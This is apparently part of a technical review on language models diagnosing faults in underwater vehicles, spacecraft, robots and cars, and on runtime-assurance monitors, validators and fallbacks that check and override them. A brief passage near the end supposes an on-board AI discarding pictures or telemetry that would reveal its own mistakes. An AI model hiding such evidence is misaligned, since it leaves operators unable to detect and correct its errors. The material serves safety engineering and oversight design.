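| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% |
| Nemotron Nano | 60–78% | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 | 30–42% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 10–28% | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% |

The last four columns show the share of correct decisions in 30 trials each. The ranges for diagnosis cover the three prompts, which differed in how much engineering guidance they gave. There were too few trials to tell whether the guidance helped overall.

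Counting a diagnosis as correct when the right cause is among the top three is lenient for a vehicle that has to act alone. GPT-5.5 ranked the correct cause first in 75% of trials with the fullest prompt and 43% with the shortest. The best of the smaller models did so in 20% to 30% of trials.

Gemma 4 aborted every time, so it made the right decision in exactly half of its trials. A one-line script that aborts after any alarm would have scored the same. Nemotron Nano scored about 48%, although it was the best of the small models at diagnosis. GPT-5.5 averaged 79% and gpt-oss 63%.

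These averages give both kinds of error equal weight, though they are rarely equally serious. A needless abort in open water wastes a mission, while wrongly continuing could lose the vehicle. Under ice, a needless abort could also lose the vehicle, because it would float up against the ice.

### Why a correct diagnosis was not enough

GPT-5.5 made the wrong decision in 20 of its 30 descents with a large shift. It missed the correct cause in only 16 of its 120 trials. Even if all 16 misses occurred in the large-shift descents, at least four of the wrong decisions followed a correct diagnosis, and the real number is probably higher. Gemma 4, by contrast, aborted correctly after every large shift but usually failed to name the cause.

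One reason is that naming the fault isn't enough to decide what to do. "The weight has moved forward" is a correct diagnosis of both shifts, but the vehicle should continue after the small one and abort after the large one. The model also has to judge how far the weight has moved compared with what the elevator can hold. This is harder during a descent, when the vehicle is meant to be nose-down and getting deeper. The large shift was also closer to the elevator's limit in the descent than in the cruise.

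The models' written reasoning also suggests that diagnosing and deciding are separate skills. The model gpt-oss weighed the risks of continuing and aborting in 90% of its trials, compared with 15% for Nemotron Nano, and it made the best decisions of the three small models. But it often concluded early that the elevator was broken and then did calculations that never tested that diagnosis, even though the readings showed that the elevator was following its commands.

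A simple rule might have made better decisions than all four models. In the simulation, the elevator stays at its stop after a large shift but still has force available after a small one. A script that aborts when the elevator has been at its stop for, say, a minute should therefore get all four cases right. Halba and colleagues did not test such a rule, though they recommend that the control software calculate how much force the elevator has left. The rule's author would have to foresee a saturated elevator but not a sliding battery, much as symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants don't require operators to know the cause of an accident.

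The diagnosis could still be useful later, for instance to decide whether a vehicle that carries on should avoid low speeds, where the elevator is weaker.

The small models were also slow. The median response took about 45 seconds for Gemma 4, 240 for Nemotron Nano and 250 for gpt-oss. The vehicle, at cruising speed with its nose 30 degrees down, would descend about 25 metres in 45 seconds and 140 metres in 250 seconds. There is no figure for GPT-5.5, which runs in a data centre that a submerged vehicle could not reach anyway. Halba and colleagues therefore want the conventional software to hold the vehicle in a safe state while the model works, so the vehicle would still need a good scripted response.

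### The same gap in other tasks

The gap between knowing and acting also appears in tasks unrelated to broken machines. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems and a slower reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, web browsing and programming. They asked the system to choose the next action in each situation, and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked.

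For each of the six most accurate systems, at least 73% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Among them, GPT-6.1 had the highest share, at 85%, but it also got all the facts right in 94% of situations. If its errors had nothing to do with the facts, about 94% of them would have followed correct answers. It chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations where it had the facts right and in 30% of the others, so knowing the facts helped a lot but did not guarantee the right action.

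Li and colleagues also generated situations in which the answers to the factual questions fully determined the right action. Some systems could answer these questions and choose the right action every time when given the answers, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both at once. When a short program applied the rule to the systems' own answers, it chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time.

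For the underwater vehicle, this suggests having the model estimate the shift and a program compare it with the elevator's limit. That works only if someone can write the comparison. In the more realistic situations, where no such rule was available, giving the systems the correct facts improved most of them by no more than 7 points.

Overreacting to a problem, as Gemma 4 did with its constant aborts, can also do more harm than ignoring it. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four leading models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a congested port. The models identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but two of the four had higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that ignored every warning sign. Their records suggest that they often paid more for protection than it was worth.

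The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment. In only 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, the models mentioned the right next step in their reasoning but did not follow it in their final decision.

### Ten spacecraft anomalies

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, tested decisions without diagnosis. They described ten anomalies to three language models, mostly on planned spacecraft, and gave a fixed list of options for each. Each model answered every question six times, which made 180 answers in all. Llama 3.3 chose correctly for 80% of the anomalies, Qwen3 for 60% and DeepSeek-V3 for 50%.

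Repeating the questions makes the study look larger than it is, because a model nearly always gave the same answer to the same question. With only ten anomalies, Llama's score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

The test also skipped the difficult step of recognising the anomaly in raw sensor data. *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for satellite repair, cites an evaluation in which off-the-shelf language models handled one signal at a time reasonably well but failed when they had to interpret many together.

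Models might be most useful where help from Earth is furthest away, so de Curtò and colleagues gave each anomaly a score for how much autonomy the radio delay forces on the system:

```
autonomy score = log10(round-trip delay in seconds + 1) / 5
```

A 14-minute signal round trip to Mars scores 0.585, and one of over two and a half hours to Saturn's moon Titan scores 0.796. The correlation between this score and how much the three models agreed was only 0.143, and chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 69% of the time. But ten anomalies are too few to rule out a link, since plausible values for the correlation run from −0.58 to 0.75.

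Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that they are right. In one anomaly, the clocks in a swarm of tiny probes near Jupiter had drifted apart. Llama and Qwen3 both chose to correct them at once, with a stated confidence of 0.92. The right answer was to tolerate the drift, because the correction took eight minutes and would lose more observing time than it saved. A majority vote of the three models would still have chosen the correction.

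The models' stated confidence averaged 0.84 for right answers and 0.82 for wrong ones, so a rule that puts a spacecraft into safe mode whenever confidence is low would hardly have distinguished such mistakes from correct answers.

A script that always took the most cautious option scored 0% because that option was not the right answer to any of the ten anomalies. De Curtò and colleagues present the score as evidence that the models add value, but safe mode is often the right answer in practice, so a fairer test would include anomalies that call for it. The cautious script scored 50% on the underwater trials because half of them called for an abort.

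### Plans that succeed and cause harm

A spacecraft or robot may also need a sequence of actions to deal with a fault, and each action can have side effects. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models overlook these side effects. Its tasks involve robots without faults, but the dangers resemble wrong-state failures.

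In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach. The safe plan is to open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. The model receives the list of possible actions and the fact that a child is near the table, but nobody tells it that this makes the table dangerous. A program then follows the plan step by step and adds to a danger count whenever an action meets a hidden condition:

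```
action:      put the knife on the table
condition:   a child is near the table
effect:      danger count + 1
```

A plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with a danger count of zero. The program applies fixed rules, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for 28.7% (28.3% in the paper's abstract). GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but nearly a fifth of its working plans were dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced working plans for 93% of the tasks, and about half of those were dangerous.

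Models often became safer overall simply because more of their plans worked. To separate these two effects, the researchers also checked whether a model avoided the danger even when its plan could not be carried out. The share of safe, working plans was close to the product of two rates:

```
safe, working plans ≈ working plans × plans that avoid the danger
```

When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step before answering, its share of safe, working plans rose from 19% to 56%. The share that worked rose from 51% to 99%, but the share that avoided the danger rose only from 46% to 57%. A team that measured only safe, working plans might overestimate how much the model had improved at noticing hazards.

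The researchers selected tasks that a panel of models had found difficult, so the tasks are harder than average. Some of the dangers are breaches of manners or privacy, such as interrupting a church service, rather than physical dangers. On physical dangers alone, GPT-5 produced safe plans for 87% of the tasks.

In other respects the test was easier than a real emergency, since nearly every available action was relevant to the goal, while a spacecraft has hundreds of commands unrelated to any particular fault. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, the share of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The smaller GPT-5-mini still produced a working plan almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points.

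### A validator for each proposal

A separate check could stop a dangerous plan before the machine carries it out. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe how this could work in a chemical plant. The model can only propose an action, and a validator must accept it before anything moves:

```
model proposes an action
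validator accepts:   carry out the action
validator rejects:   tell the model why, and let it try again
no attempts left:    start the scripted fallback
```

The validator can use a map of the plant to check that a proposed route exists and that the named valves and pumps belong to it. This takes almost no time, so the model can make many attempts. In one of the two example plants, three tanks empty into a fourth through a main pump or a bypass pump. The model should switch to the bypass if the main pump fails, but switching would be an overreaction if only a sensor fails, because the main pump still works.

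In the other example, a reactor that produces heat, the validator has to simulate the plant because a map is not enough to tell workable proposals from unworkable ones. Deposits gradually build up on the reactor's cooling surfaces, and the cooling valve opens wider until it is fully open. The model could then propose a lower temperature, which looks reasonable but is impossible to reach. The remedy is to feed in less material so that the reaction produces less heat. Running the simulation takes longer, which leaves time for fewer attempts.

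Vyas and colleagues deliberately report no performance figures, so their tutorial describes a design but doesn't show that it works. As an invented example of what a validator could achieve, suppose 30% of the model's proposals are dangerous, the validator catches 90% of those and never rejects a good one, and the model gets three independent attempts.

```
                        one attempt    up to three attempts
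good action                 70%               94%
dangerous action             3%                4%
scripted fallback           27%                2%
```

The extra attempts mostly replace the fallback with good actions, but each one is another chance for the validator to approve a dangerous proposal. Extra attempts don't help with a danger the validator has no rule for, because it can't catch any proposal that involves that danger. In the knife task, a validator that checked only whether the plan reached the goal would approve putting the knife on the table. To reject that plan, it needs the hidden rule about the child, which somebody has to write beforehand.

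Checking decisions in simulation has a similar weakness, because the simulation must include the fault. If the validator on the underwater vehicle simulated a healthy vehicle, the simulated elevator would raise the nose and the validator would approve a decision to continue. To reject that decision, it would need a rough estimate of how far the weight had moved, which is what the model has to infer. In Halba and colleagues' trials, the check on the mission files mainly covered syntax, so it could not catch such errors.

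Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model if existing rules already cover the problem, if the range of faults is narrow, or if the plant must react within milliseconds. The remaining uses are slow decisions in complicated plants, where an operator might otherwise spend several minutes reading procedures. The Iberian grid collapsed far too quickly for this approach.

*AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently, on a robotic arm built to resemble that of a lander on one of Jupiter's or Saturn's icy moons. A program with an explicit model of the arm detects and locates faults. A language model helps decide whether to go ahead with collecting a sample, and simpler software carries out recovery steps, from retrying to recalibrating a joint. If the arm is beyond repair, the lander enters safe mode and signals for help. The tests used real hardware,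 which is an advance on simulation, but the language model, GPT-4o, ran over an internet connection, which a lander would not have.

### Known faults and changing models

All 480 underwater trials involved the same kind of fault, and none included a false alarm. A model that aborts after every alarm, as Gemma 4 did, could be a serious nuisance on a vehicle whose monitor is too sensitive.

The researchers also knew the answer when they wrote the prompts. To avoid giving it away, Halba and colleagues wrote a prompt that covered eight areas of engineering in similar detail and named only the symptom. But one of the eight was static stability, which deals with how weight placement affects a vehicle's tilt, and Nemotron Nano made real use of that part in 94% of its trials. A fault that nobody had foreseen might not belong to any of the eight areas. The spacecraft anomalies have the same problem,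 since the researchers took both the questions and the correct answers from their own calculations.

A harder test would use faults from operating records, chosen by engineers who had not seen the prompt, and mix them with harmless alarms. Such records exist, since the fleet in which the battery slid forward has spent more than 36,000 hours at sea.

Results for a particular model also go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues ran the commercial models in November 2025, and several already have successors. Newer models may well do better, but an operator can't assume every update is an improvement. Even a model that keeps its name can change. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 decisions on a commercial system after five days, about 100 were different.

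Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend that operators fix the version of the model, log it with every decision and replay a set of recorded faults before each update. gpt-oss could repeat its 120 underwater trials overnight on one desktop computer, at 250 seconds each. The replay would show whether an update had made the model worse at handling a sliding battery, but it would not test the model on unrecorded faults, which are the main reason to have a model on board.

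## Engineering analysis and standards: what delegation costs

No test covers faults that nobody has recorded, so engineers who let a machine reason need a way to limit the harm when it reasons badly. They usually add a simpler program that checks each decision and takes over if necessary. That program is itself a scripted response, and it has many of the limits that made reasoning attractive.

### What operators give up

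Engineers can test a script by creating its trigger condition and checking the response. A reasoner may meet a combination of readings that nobody tried and produce an action that nobody listed, so engineers have to run it many times and count its failures. In commercial aviation, such testing can't produce enough evidence. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) states that designers must show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. To show by flying alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails no more often than that, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

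Reasoning also takes time, power and memory. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, timed a robot's decision software on a small on-board computer. It typically took 0.59 seconds to choose among 16 actions, drew 48 watts and used 9.4 gigabytes of memory. The fixed safety check on the same robot took 0.014 seconds. Radiation-tolerant computers are usually slower than commercial ones, so a spacecraft would probably take longer to make the same decision.

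The reasoner's power use matters most after a power fault, which is also when a spacecraft may most need a diagnosis. For example, a small satellite in safe mode that uses 20 watts and has 100 watt-hours left in its battery can survive for five hours. Running a 48-watt reasoner continuously would cut that to about an hour and a half. Ten minutes of use would shorten survival by 24 minutes, which is worthwhile if the reasoner detects that the solar arrays face away from the Sun.

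The reasoner may also be wrong without any warning. The language models' confidence in their answers about spacecraft, for example, was almost as high when the answers were wrong as when they were right.

After an accident, it can be hard to establish who was responsible. JAXA's investigators traced Hitomi's wrong thruster settings to an operator working without a manual and to a check that nobody made. If a language model had chosen those settings, the investigators would also have had to consider the people who trained it, wrote its prompt, set the alarm limits and approved it for flight. A log of the model's inputs and proposals would have helped them reconstruct the decision, but not determine who should have prevented it.

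### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify, such as a reasoning program, a neural network or a human pilot. A monitor checks the machine and the proposed actions, and a switching rule sets when control passes to a simple, verified controller. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture.

```
every control period:
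    complex controller proposes an action
    monitor predicts the machine's state one period later

    if the simple controller could recover from that state:
        carry out the proposed action
    otherwise:
        simple controller takes over
```

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this one-step prediction for a robot that follows a path. The paper also adds a minimum wait before the complex controller regains control, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

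The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish states that break no safety limit from the smaller set in which the machine can also stay within the limits from then on.

In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches a wall at a steady 20 metres per second, and a monitor checks the distance ten times a second.

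```
braking distance at 8 m/s²                   25 m
distance before the brakes act (0.3 s)        6 m
distance covered until the next check         2 m
switch if the wall is closer than            33 m
```

If the monitor waits until the wall is 25 metres away, the car hits it at about 35 kilometres an hour. Monitors of this kind generally need a margin like the two metres in the third line. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it. Engineers start with the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, then shrink it by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step.

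Runtime assurance has already saved at least one pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A collision-avoidance system, which the US Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at the average speed of the dive.

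*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests on another F-16, in which a system enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and location. The system blended safe commands with the pilot's own, changing the pilot's as little as possible. In both cases the complex controller was a person, so the flights don't show how often a reasoning program would need correcting. But the method does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the proof for the simple controller still holds if an operator replaces one language model with another.

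### The price of caution

Engineers rarely know exactly which states the simple controller can recover from. They may overestimate the range, so that the switch comes too late, or underestimate it, so that the simple controller takes over when nothing is wrong. For example, the car above needs 58 metres to stop on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s². A monitor always set for a wet road would trigger the switch 25 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one.

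*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Simplex with three other kinds of runtime assurance.

| Method | How it intervenes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Makes the smallest change that keeps the action safe | Can turn on and off rapidly near the limit, which wears out motors |
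| Blending | Mixes the two controllers' commands gradually | Commands can cancel each other, and the mixture is hard to prove safe |
| Online reachability | Predicts all possible future states in every cycle | Needs heavy computing that may not finish in time |
| Simplex | Switches to the simple controller | A cautious limit makes it switch early |

One method reduces the early switching by doing most of the calculation before the machine operates. For each of several simple controllers, it works out the recoverable states under many different conditions. During operation, the software selects the results that fit the current conditions, just as a car's monitor could use one limit for dry roads and another for wet. On a wheeled robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of a control period. The robot stayed safe in simulations with injected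 faults, and the method also protected a real robot from the mistakes of a controller trained by imitation.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on a model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real machine differs significantly from that model. Designers can allow for some uncertainty, such as a range of braking forces, but they have to choose the range beforehand.

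An unforeseen fault may fall outside the range a monitor assumes. On the underwater vehicle with the sliding battery, a monitor that assumed a healthy vehicle would have treated many states as recoverable when they no longer were. Runtime assurance therefore protects a machine better against bad decisions than against faults that change how the machine behaves.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that the simple controller and the monitor must run correctly in every cycle. Lunar Trailblazer's computer kept rebooting, so it could not have met that condition. Hitomi's safe hold acted as the simple controller and spun the satellite until it broke.

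### Checking a language model's driving decisions

The monitors described so far check actions that last a fraction of a second. A language model usually chooses a longer action, such as a lane change, so the check has to cover everything that could happen before the car completes it. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) does this for a simulated car. The model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, each combining a speed change with a choice of lane. Software converts each manoeuvre into a logical formula. "Stop", for example, means that the car's speed eventually falls to nearly zero and stays there.

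The software then calculates, step by step, every position and speed the car could reach while carrying out the manoeuvre and avoiding other vehicles. If none remain at some step, it rejects the manoeuvre and tries the model's next choice. The calculated set is slightly too large, so an empty set proves the manoeuvre is unsafe, but a planner must still find an actual path if the set is not empty. If the software rejects all three choices, or the model responds too late, the car follows a prepared emergency plan.

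In one scene, the car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane, but after 2.4 seconds every position the car could reach overlapped the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. Changing lane at the same speed failed too. Slowing down in the same lane avoided a collision but broke a traffic rule, because the car could not keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which German law forbids without good reason. So the car made a scripted emergency stop, which did not depend on the model.

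Lin and colleagues also tested the system in motorway traffic against DiLu, an earlier language-model driver. The table combines their results for three levels of traffic.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Time steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu, without a reachability check | 67 of 90 | None |
| Check against other cars' most likely paths | 72 of 90 | 7% |
| Most likely paths and traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 25% |
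| Check against every path other cars could take | 90 of 90 | 6% |
| Every possible path and traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 26% |

The 90 six-second runs total nine minutes of driving and repeat ten starting situations at each level of traffic. The mathematical argument is better evidence because it guarantees that the car avoids collisions as long as other drivers stay within the assumed rules and physical limits. Predicting only the most likely paths gives no such guarantee, since an unexpected move by another driver can leave the car with no safe option before the emergency plan starts. This is the same timing problem as in the car and wall example.

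When the check covered every possible path, adding the traffic rules reduced the average distance per run from 96 to 76 metres. This was partly because many runs began with the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first.

Speed is a bigger obstacle to using such a system on a real road. GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds per answer, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 111 metres. The simulated car made a decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulation must have paused while the model worked. A smaller model on a desktop computer took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds, and even checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was faster than waiting for a language model. The checker could therefore find a safe manoeuvre without the language model, which helps choose a sensible one.

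A check of this kind, like the validator in a chemical plant, covers only what its designers put into it. *GARV* (2026) describes a checker that examines robot plans and returns either a certificate or an example of a route that breaks a rule. The certificate holds only for the map, the rules and the description of the robot's actions given to the checker.

Most checks also cover only immediate dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they look for collisions or for a car leaving the road, and proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its mission with its remaining resources. Spacecraft need a similar check during an orbit insertion, when entering safe mode avoids immediate harm but makes the spacecraft miss its chance to orbit the planet.

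Verifying the language model itself, instead of adding the extra machinery, is infeasible with current tools if a large model controls the robot from camera picture to movement, according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026). The paper instead has the large model interpret the picture and the instruction, while a separate module chooses the final action with the help of simple measurements such as distances to obstacles. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying that module. This works for collisions, which a distance sensor can detect, but distance alone does not identify a diver's flag.

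### Fallback ladders

A fallback ladder is a series of emergency steps in a fixed order. Zhong and colleagues built one for robots whose software proposes several actions at a time. A learned model ranks the actions by their expected progress and risk. Eight fixed checks then remove any that would, for example, cause a collision, overload a joint or leave the robot unable to stop in time. If no action passes, the robot starts on the ladder:

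1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for that robot.
2. Reverse to the last position where at least one action passed the checks.
3. Generate a larger and more varied set of actions, and check those.
4. Ask a person to take control remotely.

This order differs from the one proposed for chemical plants, where the language model gets several attempts before the script starts. Stopping first gives the robot time to compute a response, as long as standing still is safe.

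The researchers tested each version of the system in 600 simulated episodes. Without any checks, the robot collided in 18% of episodes. The fixed checks prevented most of these collisions, cutting the rate to 4%, and adding the learned ranking lowered it to 3%. The ranking did more to help the robot complete its task, raising the share of successful episodes from 55% to 62% and reducing use of the ladder from 11% to 8%. The researchers work for a robotics company and did not test the system on a real robot.

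The robot's last step is to request help, and it stays where it is until somebody responds. The driving system's last step is emergency braking. Both sequences therefore end in a scripted response, which has the same limits as any other. Zhong and colleagues list among these limits a transparent obstacle that the sensor misses, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. Stopping is also the wrong action in front of a fire engine, and a descending lander can't stop.

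### A break-even calculation

A reasoner that handles unforeseen events better than a script can still make a machine less reliable overall if it also takes over events the script would have handled well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of all events are unforeseen, and the monitor recognises 80% of those and sends them to the reasoner. The reasoner succeeds in 60% of them, compared with 20% for the script. On foreseen events, the reasoner succeeds in 75% and the script in 98%.

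```
gain on unforeseen events:  0.05 × 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.20)      =  0.016
loss on foreseen events:    0.95 × share × (0.98 − 0.75)     =  0.2185 × share
break-even share:           0.016 / 0.2185                   =  7.3%

share = foreseen events that the monitor wrongly sends to the reasoner
```

With the script alone, the machine handles 94.1% of all events. If the monitor raises no false alarms, adding the reasoner increases this to 95.7%. If the monitor wrongly sends the reasoner more than about 7% of the foreseen events, the machine does worse than with the script alone.

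The monitor for unfamiliar scenes in the drone experiments was set to raise a false alarm on one normal scene in 20, not far below the break-even rate of 7%. At 5%, false alarms would cancel about two thirds of the gain. Foreseen events are so much more common than unforeseen ones that, at break-even, they make up nearly two thirds of the events the reasoner receives.

The break-even share falls to 1.4% if unforeseen events make up 1% of events instead of 5%. If the reasoner succeeds in 90% of foreseen events instead of 75%, the monitor can misdirect up to 21% of them. A team might therefore gain more by teaching the reasoner the standard responses than by improving how it handles unforeseen events.

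The calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure on an unforeseen event is ten times as bad as one on a foreseen event, the break-even share rises to 73%, and almost any monitor is good enough. If the reasoner can turn a routine fault into the loss of the spacecraft, the break-even share falls instead.

Designers can avoid much of the problem by running the script first and starting the reasoner only if the script fails, as in a spacecraft that enters safe mode and then diagnoses itself. This keeps the script's 98% on foreseen events, but it requires that the script do no harm when it is wrong and leave enough time for a second attempt. Hitomi met neither condition well, because its thrusters made the spin worse and left about half an hour.

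### Where to put the reasoning

The reasoning can be done on the machine, on a larger computer elsewhere, or by a person. Using a larger computer elsewhere makes decisions faster but less dependable. When Zhong and colleagues moved the learned model to a desktop graphics card on a local network, the typical decision time fell from 0.59 to 0.165 seconds. The card drew 310 watts, none of it from the robot's battery. About one decision in 250 exceeded the time limit, or one every 41 seconds if the robot decides continuously. The safety checks stayed on the robot, so a late answer made the robot less effective but did not disable its protection.

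A spacecraft in low orbit has a connection only when it passes over a ground station. *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models on the ground could repair satellite software during these short contacts. The models read the source code, wrote corrections, tested them and sent them up. In six simulated groups of 16 to 64 satellites, the first contact lasted 90 seconds and the deadline was ten minutes.

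The method restored 192 of 224 faulty programs. A scripted table of restarts and configuration resets restored 36, and a watchdog that only restarted programs restored 18. These totals exaggerate the method's advantage, because a restart or reset could fix only 84 of the faults. The table fixed all of these in the three groups whose relay satellite worked, but none in the other three, where the relay itself was broken.

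In one group of 32 satellites, sending each repair as soon as it was ready restored 32 programs, but holding the corrected code until the last test was finished restored only 8. The faults were known to the researchers, though not to the models, and came from only five repair problems copied across many satellites. So the results give little evidence of how the method would handle a wide variety of new faults.

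Ground repair also works only if the spacecraft can survive the wait and accept new software. Lunar Trailblazer's operators had their corrections ready but could not send them. Luo and colleagues assume that a separate update program on each satellite always works.

Some designs combine on-board reasoning with fixed rules. Geng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Orbit-AWARE*, consider satellites that choose which pictures to send to Earth after a disaster. If the program that chooses becomes unreliable, it may discard the pictures that would reveal its mistakes. Their satellite therefore keeps a sample of pictures chosen independently of the program. An on-board agent investigates signs of trouble and proposes a response, fixed rules determine whether it is allowed, and people on the ground retrain the program. In their case study, this delivered 14.3% more of the important pictures than a purely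 rule-based method with the same transmission budget.

On-board diagnosis has the same weakness, although the study does not cover spacecraft faults. A reasoner that also selects which readings to send to Earth could leave out those that contradict its diagnosis. Operators would be wise to have some telemetry bypass the reasoner.

| Place | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Contact is slow or absent | Limited power, memory and computing |
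| On a larger computer nearby | The machine stays in one area | Late answers and lost connections |
| On the ground, with delayed repair | The machine can wait safely | Needs contact and a working updater |
| Person on call | Requests are rare and unrelated | Overload when many machines need help together |

These options can back each other up. A spacecraft might use a script for the first seconds, a small on-board program for the next hour, and the ground team after that. Each stage has to leave the spacecraft in a state from which the next can continue, which again calls for tested scripts.

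### What an approval covers

Before a machine with learned software goes into service, its developers usually have to argue that it is safe enough. Hodge and colleagues describe the most common form of this argument, the safety case, which combines evidence with a structured explanation of why the evidence is sufficient. Developers identify the dangers of the whole machine, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component. Independent testers then check whether the components meet those requirements.

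A component can meet its requirements and still be dangerous. In engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs. The Cruise car's pull-over would have passed verification, because the car did what its designers intended after a side impact. Validation is harder for unforeseen events because nobody can write down in advance what the user will need.

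The safety case also applies only within the conditions the developers designed the machine for. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume its guarantees hold outside them. They want the machine to detect when it leaves those conditions and to record anything that contradicts the safety case, and they want developers to keep the case up to date throughout the machine's life. The machine's immediate response to such an alert would also be scripted, since they want it planned before deployment.

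A reasoner's main purpose is to deal with events outside the design, where the evidence for approval is weakest. Runtime assurance can avoid this problem by letting developers seek approval for the simple controller and the switching rule, without proving that every decision of the reasoner is right. Hobbs and colleagues call this a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. Developers can also update the reasoner without repeating the proof, which is useful because language models change every few months. A bad update would then mostly cause the simple controller to intervene more often, and the increase would alert the operators.

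But they add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, and that designers still need some confidence in the complex controller itself. A poor reasoner will trigger its fallback far more often than the designers planned. A fallback that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail about once in 10,000 years if the machine needs it once a year, but about once every 14 months if the reasoner triggers it every hour.
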